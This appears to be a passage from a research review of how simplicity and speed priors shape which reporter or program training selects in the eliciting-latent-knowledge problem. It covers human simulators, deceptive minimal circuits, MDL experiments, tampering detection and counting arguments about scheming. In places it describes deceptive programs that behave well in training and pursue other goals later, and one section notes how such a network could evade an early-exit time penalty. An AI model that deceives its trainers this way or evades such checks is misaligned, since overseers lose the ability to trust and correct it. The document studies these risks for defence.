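The training questions must also include some that extra inference helps to answer. Deciphering an encrypted message is hard, but probably too hard for both reporters. If every training question is either easy or impossible for both, the simulator can stop after a modest amount of inference and the translator loses its advantage. Christiano and colleagues still found this approach more hopeful than penalizing length, because they couldn't rule out a clever data set that would give the translator a large enough advantage.

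### The translator's other rivals

Hubinger was more sceptical. If the penalty for running time is high enough, the program with the lowest penalty is a lookup table, so the designer has to penalise length as well. The translator's length then counts against it again. The translator must also have a lower total penalty than every other way of answering the questions, including faster versions of the human simulator.

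Some invented numbers show how these conditions interact. Suppose the data contain 100 million yes-or-no answers, so a lookup program takes about 100 million bits. A second version of the human simulator skips most of its inference when nothing in the footage looks unusual. Lengths and totals are in millions of bits:

| Program | Length | Seconds per question | Total at 10,000 bits per second | Total at 1 million | Total at 10 million | Total at 100 million |
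|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 10 | 100 | 11 | 110 | 1,010 | 10,010 |
| Simulator with shortcuts | 12 | 10 | 12.1 | 22 | 112 | 1,012 |
| Direct translator | 50 | 1 | 50 | 51 | 60 | 150 |
| Lookup program | 100 | about 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

As the charge for running time rises, each of the four programs in turn has the lowest total. The translator is selected only if the charge is between about 4.2 million and 50 million bits for each second of running time. With 53 million answers instead of 100 million, the lookup program would be short enough that no charge would select the translator. A designer who doesn't know the programs' real lengths and running times can't tell whether a suitable charge exists.

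Penalising running time also favours programs that leave out whatever the training data didn't require. In Hubinger's example, a box contains bouncing balls, and during training most of them collide only with their neighbours. The shortest program has one rule for collisions between any two balls. A faster program checks only neighbouring balls, and it fails once the balls mix. More varied training data would expose the mistake. A prior against slow programs might also predict physical systems badly, because the equations of quantum mechanics fit on a page but take enormous computation to simulate. But nobody can use an ideal simplicity prior either, and many things people want to predict, including other people, work under tight limits on energy and time.

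A lookup table is not always the fastest program, either. A commenter pointed out that finding one entry among a million takes about 20 successive steps, even in a circuit that does much of its work in parallel, while checking whether a number is odd takes one. Hubinger accepted this but assumed that realistic tasks take longer than a lookup.

### What the loss bound covers

Filan and colleagues provide some reassurance about prediction. Their bound applies to noisy sequences as well as to those that a program determines completely, provided that a program can estimate the probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. Let L be the expected loss of a predictor that knows the true process. A predictor based on their speed prior then has

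extra expected loss ≤ 2D + 2√(L × D)

where D grows only logarithmically with the length of the sequence. If D is 20 and the informed predictor makes 1,000 errors, the speed prior makes at most about 323 more. If the informed predictor makes none, it makes at most 40.

The proof doesn't work for Schmidhuber's prior on noisy sequences. That prior counts a program's length twice, which in effect squares the probability it assigns to the data. It might assign n tosses of a fair coin a probability of about 2^(−2n) instead of 2^(−n), and the resulting bound on the loss grows in proportion to the sequence's length. Filan and colleagues suspect that no good bound exists but leave the question open.

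These guarantees hold only if the time penalty is logarithmic. A lookup program for a million binary symbols takes about a million bits. A 1,000-bit program that computes them in a million squared steps scores only about 1,040, because the logarithm of its running time adds about 40 bits, so the lookup program has almost no influence. The theorem does not cover a penalty steep enough to favour the translator, and under such a penalty the lookup table is a serious alternative again.

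No algorithm can closely approximate either prior in polynomial time on every input. The proof resembles Putnam's construction. If a fast approximation existed, a fast program could generate a sequence that the approximation always predicts wrongly, but the loss bound allows only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence. On sequences that a fast program generates, an algorithm can approximate Schmidhuber's prior in polynomial time, but the known method for the newer prior still takes exponential time.

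### Average time and maximum time

Penalizing running time might also disfavor deceptive programs. In this literature, a deceptive program performs well during training because it has worked out that doing so serves some other goal, which it pursues later. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022) argues that this reasoning takes computation that an honest program doesn't need.

A limit on the maximum time per input may not remove a deceptive program. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps and an easy question needs 100. The deceptive program can use the other 900 steps for planning without exceeding the limit. A charge for average time counts those steps, so the honest program has the lower total if the two are otherwise equal. The honest program's advantage shrinks if the deceptive program can store its conclusions and look them up later.

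Designers can roughly penalize a neural network's average running time by using early exits. They attach an output to each of several layers and penalize the network for using the later ones. The essay notes that a program that is already deceptive could get around this by leaving one necessary detail until the end, which would give it more time to compute.

### Reading early and staying consistent

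Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it depends on. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen later tears. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will tear, because a person watching would notice the tear. The designer would also need to penalize the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest.

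In the counterexample, a robber first disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is disabled, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet clear whether it will be stolen. A reporter can therefore answer "safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. This reporter is faster than the translator, but its answer is wrong if the robber steals the diamond. The Alignment Research Center found that the same counterexample defeats proposals to penalize a reporter for the number of the predictor's variables it reads.

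Checking answers for consistency across many inputs could make imitation slower. If two scenes are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a human simulator reports tampering only for that one, and the difference might expose the simulator. To avoid this, it would have to process many other inputs before answering. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is usually a way to appear consistent that takes less computation.

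For example, a reporter could use an intermediate model that is slightly better than the human one. Suppose the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. Consulting the intermediate model a million times would still take far less computation than going through the predictor once. One reader doubted that this would always be enough, because the intermediate model would miss many things that the predictor represents. Christiano and colleagues also consider their argument far from conclusive.

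Another entry in the Alignment Research Center's competition proposed training a series of gradually more powerful predictors, each with a reporter, and penalizing only the difference between successive reporters. Direct translation might be the shortest method for a very simple predictor, and small updates might then preserve it. This may fail when a predictor adds a new way of making predictions, such as tracking individual cells in the Game of Life after tracking gliders. The translator then needs a whole new part at once, and adding a human simulator for those predictions may be the smaller change.

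### Are the smallest circuits safe?

A Boolean circuit combines bits with gates such as AND, OR and NOT and has no loops, so its size reflects both the length of its description and how much it computes. A loop that runs a million times can be written in one line of a program, but a circuit needs about a million copies of the repeated part. A circuit that ran the ordering search directly would need gates for every ordering, so penalizing gates rules out this search even though its program is short.

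In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning a system with its own goals that solves the problem only while doing so serves them. He suspected that it couldn't. If part of the circuit computes whether to solve the problem and always outputs "yes" on the relevant inputs, replacing that part with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that works equally well.

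This is hard to turn into a proof. The parts of a computation may be tangled together, perhaps by cryptographic scrambling, so that no efficient procedure could find and remove the unnecessary part. A smaller circuit would still exist, but a proof couldn't rely on constructing it efficiently. The question also needs careful wording, because a circuit that predicts a scheming opponent in a game may have to contain a model of that opponent.

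Hubinger argued for a conditional answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019):

1. Consider a varied set of tasks, such as classifying pictures according to different sets of examples. Suppose the smallest circuit that handles them all searches for a suitable program for each task and then runs it.
2. Suppose that for at least one task, this search finds a deceptive program.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that begins by drawing one of them at random. The same circuit is the smallest for the combined task.
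4. The smallest circuit for a single task can therefore produce deceptive behaviour.

The argument relies on the difference between a fast search and a search for fast programs. The quickest way to find a working program is probably to look for one that is easy to reach, which is likely to be short. A penalty on circuit size applies to the outer circuit, but a preference for short programs can return inside that circuit.

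One reader objected that the smallest circuit would not need to search. People train classifiers because they don't know how to write good ones directly, but the smallest circuit is chosen from all possible circuits, including those that already contain the right methods. Hubinger replied with the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. If the set of functions is large enough, storing the answers takes a large circuit, and it seems hard to do better than searching by moving downhill.

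Another reader noticed that the proof uses no fact about search or deception, so any property could replace deception in it. The formal part shows only that many tasks can be combined into one. The conclusion is therefore only as plausible as the first two assumptions.

Christiano found Hubinger's answer reasonably convincing but asked whether the search for small circuits was the problem. If the designer had a safe way of searching, people evaluating a model's forecasts could favour forecasts produced by that method. The model would then have an incentive to use the method in its own searches. Christiano was unsure whether a penalty on computation could apply at every level in this way.

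### A circuit prior with two additions

In 2022 Hubinger and Kate Woolverton examined a "consistent circuit prior" for reporters, which halves a circuit's weight for each additional gate and considers only reporters whose answers are consistent with each other. The consistency requirement rules out the plain human simulator, but not a reporter that imitates people on questions they can answer and bases its other answers on the consistent made-up world that needs the fewest gates. That reporter still answers the important questions wrongly. The made-up world does take some extra gates, so the requirement gives the translator a small advantage.

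They then added a term for how much a reporter reveals about the predictor. This revives the idea of rewarding reporters that shorten the description of the predictor. Let M be the predictor and H the part of it that models people. The translator works only if the whole of M is present, while the simulator needs only H. The translator then has the lower total if

gates(translator) < gates(simulator) + gates(M without H)

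Suppose M has 10 billion gates, H has 1 billion and the simulator has 2 billion. The translator must have fewer than 2 billion gates without the new term, and fewer than 11 billion with it. The term helps less if the predictor is small compared with the translation. The predictor is less likely to be that small when size is measured in gates rather than bits of program text, because a circuit has to repeat the rules of the Game of Life for every cell and every step.

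Storing a description of the predictor defeated the earlier version of this idea, but here it saves no gates overall, because each stored gate takes a gate to check and saves at most one. Checking only the predictor's size doesn't help either, because many different circuits have the same size. A small circuit that could recognize the whole predictor by examining a few of its results would save gates. Hubinger and Woolverton thought such a circuit would have to meet very demanding conditions, but couldn't rule it out.

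### Short programs with long explanations

A program's length can differ greatly from the length of an explanation of its output. For example, a short program can list the first 2,000 primes and apply SHA-512, a standard function that turns any data into a scrambled string of 512 bits. The shortest explanation of why the result begins with a particular digit probably has to include the whole computation, because nothing simpler determines that digit. Similarly, when programmers compress code into as few characters as possible, explaining why it works often takes more text than the code itself.

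An extremely slow program can have a short explanation of why its output is correct. The ordering search, for example, returns a sorted list because it stops only at an ordering that passes the test. Penalizing long explanations would therefore keep this search but remove programs that give the right answers through a long series of coincidences.

One participant in the discussion of truthful reporters suggested that penalising long explanations of a reporter's success would favour the translator. The translator works because it finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and reports it. Any other reporter that uses this representation and then processes it further takes longer to explain. The objection is that a human simulator may never use this representation. It needs only what the person would see, so its explanation can also be short.

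Since 2022, the Alignment Research Center has pursued a different use of explanations that doesn't require choosing a reporter. The designer looks for an explanation of why the predictor shows a diamond in the footage across a trusted set of cases. Normally this is because the diamond is there. If the predictor shows a diamond in a new case for a reason the explanation doesn't cover, such as a fake screen, the system raises an alarm. The alarm fails if the trusted cases include undetected tampering, because the explanation must then cover the tampering too.

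A full proof of a large network's behaviour would be far too long, so the centre proposed "heuristic" explanations, in which quantities are presumed independent until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, there would be about 6,200 pairs below a million. But the two numbers are either both odd or both even, and there are similar connections for division by 3, 5 and so on. Taking these into account raises the estimate to about 8,250, and the actual number is 8,169.

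This programme assumes that striking regularities in a network have explanations of manageable length. In 2025 the centre proposed a test of that assumption for reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits and always give different outputs for different inputs. In a random circuit with n = 20, about a million of the inputs that end in 20 zeros should give outputs that also end in 20 zeros. A circuit with no such input would be an extraordinary coincidence unless its structure explained why. The centre conjectured that every circuit with no such input has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly, and that the same check rejects any proposed explanation for almost all random circuits.

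Practical explanations are still limited to very small networks. In early 2026 the centre released a set of test networks, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters. It had explained some of the smallest, but had not fully explained one with a few hundred parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. Frontier models are many orders of magnitude larger.

Friedl et al. (2026) formalise the problem of eliciting latent knowledge using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how variables, decisions and rewards affect each other. A precise definition of honest reporting could help a designer check which reporters a proposed penalty would favour.

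### Letting people supply the prior

Another approach changes who decides what counts as simple. Imitative generalization searches for a change to people's understanding of the world that would let them make the best predictions. Let z be such a change, for instance a set of notes on how a device works. People judge how plausible z is, and a learned model predicts how they would label the data D if they accepted it. The search then minimizes

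−log P(z according to people) − log P(D according to people who accept z)

This has the form of a two-part code. The first term measures how implausible a hypothesis is to people instead of how long it is in a programming language. People who have adopted z then answer the difficult questions themselves. If z includes what the predictor has learned about tampering, their answers avoid the mistakes that a simulator of uninformed people would repeat.

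Christiano and colleagues turned to imitative generalization because training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than ordinary science. For example, training a system to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain the result. Imitative generalization would search for knowledge directly, using about as much computation as training the original predictor did, instead of waiting for assistants to discover and explain it.

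The human prior removes a hypothesis that people find implausible only if a more plausible one predicts nearly as well. Suppose a page of notes takes 1,000 bits to describe under the human prior and saves 2 million bits in predicting the data. A huge physics simulation takes 8 million bits to describe but saves 20 million. The simulation has the better total by about 10 million bits, although nobody can read it. Its description length is fixed while its savings can grow with the amount of data, so a larger data set makes this outcome more likely.

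Christiano and colleagues call the resulting difficulty ontology mismatch. The best z may leave out familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". People could use it to predict camera footage but not to say whether the diamond is in the room. They might still recognize the right translation if they saw it, even if they could never have discovered the simulation themselves. But Christiano and colleagues wanted a procedure that would identify it for any such model, and had none. Searching for a reporter that explains z to people could again produce a human simulator.

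## Which solutions trained networks select

Training a neural network usually starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, and changes them in small steps to reduce errors on the training data. This procedure, called gradient descent, doesn't normally penalize description length, so it is an open question whether trained networks resemble short programs.

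A trained network can miss the intended solution for two reasons. Another solution may score better on the objective, which is the quantity that training tries to minimize. Or the intended solution may score best, but training never finds it. A designer can often tell which happened by building the intended solution by hand and comparing its score with the trained network's.

### Measuring the preference for simple functions

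Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied functions small enough to write out in full. Their networks take seven binary inputs and give one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function corresponds to a string of 128 bits. The researchers drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. A function's prior probability is how often it comes up in these draws, before any training.

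Since K is uncomputable, they measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which gives low values to strings made of a few repeated patterns. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, as it does under the simplicity prior. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, had already found this pattern in smaller networks. But they couldn't vary the strength of the bias much, so the networks might have generalized because of some other property.

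Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. The network with the weaker bias did much worse on simple target functions, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner choosing at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

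Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The network with the stronger bias came close to halving each function's probability for every extra bit, which would cancel this growth, so its random draws were spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity.

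Among functions that fit the data, networks trained by gradient descent reached each level of complexity about as often as the prior predicted. For networks of this size, the preference for simplicity therefore seems to come mostly from the architecture and the starting weights.

The strong bias can also favor functions that are too simple. Across 1,000 training runs for each of three targets, the function that the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target. Such a function resembles the "false simple" hypothesis that ideal MDL can select.

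Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Wider starting distributions and deeper networks led to more errors. This evidence is less direct because these systems were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues also expect that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training itself introduces.

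The experiment measures which function a network computes, not the mechanism it uses, so the ordering search and merge sort would count as a single result because they compute the same function.

### Relying on the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) tested what networks do when several features each predict the label. Every image in one class joined an MNIST zero to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car, and every image in the other joined an MNIST one to a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to classify the image, but the digit was the simpler feature.

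Replacing one half of each picture with the same half of a randomly chosen picture showed which half a trained network used. Performance fell to the level of guessing when the digits were random but stayed essentially perfect when the vehicles were, so the network had ignored the vehicles.

MDL would also favour the digits if they allowed a shorter program. A different experiment, with artificial data, separates the networks' preference from MDL's. Shah and colleagues counted a feature as simpler if the boundary between the classes needed fewer straight pieces. The networks relied only on the simplest feature, even though it predicted 95% of the labels and each of the more complex ones predicted all of them.

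In this experiment, the simple feature gives no information about a tenth of the examples. With 50,000 examples, a program that used only this feature would need about 5,000 extra bits to record the remaining labels. One of the complex features needs four thresholds instead of one, which should add far fewer bits than that. MDL would therefore select the complex feature, and the networks don't use it because the search fails to find it.

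Later work has mostly confirmed the bias. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They defined the bias rigorously and showed that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples may be more complex for a network than another's.

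The view of the bias as mainly a defect has changed. Mingard and colleagues' results suggest that networks generalize because of it, at least when the target is simple. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes using it to detect shortcuts. If a problem has resisted solution for decades and a very small network appears to solve it, the network has probably found a shortcut. A designer can therefore train a small network first to check the data for shortcuts.

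### Replacing the usual objective with MDL

Ordinary training often adds a penalty for large weights. L1 regularization penalizes the sum of their absolute values, and L2 the sum of their squares. Neither measures description length, because a small weight can take many bits to encode, as Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They write weights as fractions, so 0.1 becomes 1/10, while the smaller 0.02234 becomes 1117/50,000 and takes more bits.

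One study compared MDL with L1, L2 and no regularization on six artificial languages. One language consists of a's followed by the same number of b's, another of correctly matched brackets, and another of English sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". The networks had to predict the probability of each next symbol. Each language had a "golden" network that gives the true probabilities.

The search was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. The starting population included the golden network, so the search didn't have to find it. The networks that MDL selected had a test loss within about 2% of the theoretical optimum for all six languages. The largest gaps from the optimum were 16% with L1, 21% with L2 and 39% without regularization.

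In another experiment, Abudy and colleagues started networks at golden weights for three languages and trained them with gradient descent. With L1, L2 or no regularization, the networks moved away from the golden solution and their test loss rose. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) had reported the same problem for one language, and other common techniques, such as stopping training early, didn't fix it. The objective is at fault in these cases, because training leaves the correct solution even when it starts there.

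MDL sometimes left it too. For the language with two kinds of brackets, these are the scores of two correct networks and the one that MDL selected:

| Network | Bits for the network | Bits for the training data | Total | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | 579 | 2,121.5 | 2,700.5 | 0% |
| Golden, with simplified weights | 490 | 2,121.5 | 2,611.5 | 0% |
| Selected by MDL | 327 | 2,130.3 | 2,457.3 | 2.0% |

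The selected network is slightly wrong, but its total is 154 bits lower than the better correct network's. The objective is again at fault, although more data would probably help. If the extra 8.8 bits of loss grew in proportion to the training data, the simplified golden network would have the lower total with about 19 times as much data.

The network selected for the English sentences had a different flaw. It assigned zero probability to a symbol that the grammar allows, which didn't affect its score because the case never came up in training. A single training sentence containing that case would have ruled the network out, since an event with zero probability takes infinitely many bits to encode.

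When MDL does select a correct network, the network can be small enough to understand. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks on a similar score and proved that several of them are correct for every possible input, which no test set could establish. The proofs don't establish whether a correct network uses the mechanism that a designer had in mind, but people can check this in such small networks.

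### A short solution that training does not find

The genetic algorithm is hard to use on large networks, and gradient descent can't minimize Abudy and colleagues' score because the score changes in jumps. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) built a smooth alternative for transformers that gives a short code to weights clustered around a few values. They proved that, as the limits on the transformer's size and running time increase, the lowest achievable score comes within a constant of the length of the shortest possible two-part code.

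They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They also built a transformer for this task by translating a short symbolic program into weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Errors only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
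| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution scores far better on the objective, with less than a thousandth as many bits as the one training found from random weights, so the failure comes from the search. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the code for the weights. Training had reduced this code to one broad cluster, although several narrow clusters would have made it much shorter.

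The hand-built network shows that a solution of about 870 bits exists, but not that it is the shortest. A better search might find a shorter one that fits the training strings but fails on longer strings. For this task at least, the existence of a short program does little to predict what gradient descent will find.

### Compressing one puzzle at a time

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark gives a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to complete another pair. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) solve these puzzles by compression alone. Their system, CompressARC, starts with random weights for every puzzle and sees no other puzzles.

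It searches for a short program that prints the whole puzzle, including some answer in place of the missing grid:

1. Draw a set of random numbers, z, and pass them through a small network that gives a probability for each colour in each cell.
2. Count the bits needed to specify z, plus the bits needed to correct the output wherever the puzzle's grids are known.
3. Change the network's weights and the distribution of z by gradient descent to reduce this total.
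4. After 2,000 steps, read the answer from the cells that were left free.

The score assigns the 76,000 weights a fixed length, although they have more than enough capacity to store a puzzle. The architecture makes it difficult to store one there because it treats all colours, rotations and reflections alike. Information that distinguishes red from blue, for example, has to come from z, where its bits count towards the score.

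CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, calls this generalization by such a small network remarkable. But Liao and Gu designed the architecture for these puzzles, so the result doesn't show what compression would achieve with a general-purpose network. OpenAI's o3 model, trained on data from across the internet, had scored 87.5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

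In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on which side of the grid it is on. Liao and Gu examined z after training and found that it stored the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, much as a person might describe the rule. In some repetitions, training removed one of the four parts of z that the solution needed, and the system usually never recovered the answer, which is a failure of the search.

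Other failures come from the language the programs are written in. The network can extend a pattern over a short distance but not a long one, so when a puzzle requires a long extension, it completes the edge correctly and guesses near the centre. It is less clear whether the objective also causes failures, because Liao and Gu assume from Occam's razor that the shortest program gives the right answer. One could test this assumption by filling in the correct grid for an unsolved puzzle and comparing its program length with that of the network's answer, as Shaw and colleagues did for parity.

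*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains how one picture changes into another by a sequence of learned operations, such as rotating or painting. The system multiplies the remaining error by a fixed factor for each step and chooses the number of steps that gives the smallest product. With a factor of 1.1, an extra step lowers the product only if it reduces the error by more than about 9%.

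Under this rule, the system could still pass through intermediate states that matched no possible picture, and it learned shortcuts that were useless in other sequences. Baek and colleagues added a penalty that keeps every intermediate state close to a valid picture. Recording the partly sorted lists in the sorting example has a similar purpose.

### Truth and predicted labels in language models

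The bit accounting for the two heads compares a program that reports the truth with one that predicts a person's answer. Experiments can create a small version of this choice. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the correct answer from a model's internal state.

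If a probe's training examples never mention Bob, the truth and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so the probe could learn to read either one. Examples that mention Bob show which it learned. Probes usually followed the truth, especially in the models' middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

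This result is encouraging for direct translation, but it doesn't test the argument about length. Linear probes on the same layer all have the same number of weights, so the result shows which answer is easier to read from that layer, not which has the shorter description. The models had also learned a lot about the truth before learning Bob's errors. In Christiano's problem, the labels contain mistakes that nobody has noticed, and no name like "Bob" marks where they occur.

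*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to that problem. Its four data sets contain measurements that are supposed to show whether something happened, and in some cases tampering makes all of them positive. A detector has to distinguish these cases from those in which it really happened. Their methods did better than simple baselines on most of the data sets but fell short of the best possible performance.

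In 2025, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose followed up on the Bob experiments by trying many ways of detecting unusual internal activity. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. A network therefore often contains the information needed to recognize a false answer, but a designer can't yet rely on any single method to extract it.

### What does a count of programs predict?

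Some arguments about deceptive programs rely on counting. Many goals would give a system a reason to behave well during training, and its designer intended only a few of them, so training seems more likely to produce one of the others. Joe Carlsmith discussed such arguments in a 2023 report on scheming AI systems.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. In the Boolean example, only about one in 220 billion of the 2^64 functions that fit the 64 training inputs gets at least 58 of the other 64 inputs right. Yet trained networks often do well on simple targets. Belrose and Pope concluded that one can't treat all the possibilities as equally likely. They also rejected the idea that a goal is a separate component that training fills with one of many candidates.

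Hubinger answered that they should have counted programs or settings of the network's weights instead of functions, because simple functions correspond to many more of them. With that count, generalization is no longer surprising, and a counting argument about deception could still hold. Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version of the argument, in which probabilities are proportional to the count, from a looser one. In the looser version, the large number of ways to be deceptive is only a reason not to dismiss the possibility without further evidence.

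Mingard and colleagues' results support part of each position. Choosing uniformly among the functions that fit the training data does no better than chance, so Belrose and Pope are right that counting functions equally predicts badly. But for small networks, the share of random weight settings that produce a function predicts fairly well what training finds, which Hubinger's answer depends on.

Under a simplicity prior, the number of programs matters as well as their length. One program of 1,000 bits has the same weight as 1,024 programs of 1,010 bits combined, so a large enough group of unintended programs can outweigh a shorter intended one. Applying this to deception would require knowing how many more bits a deceptive program takes than the intended one, and how many such programs there are. The experiments on Boolean functions and artificial languages measure neither. Shaw and colleagues'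 result on parity also shows that gradient descent can fail to find a very short program even when the objective rewards it.
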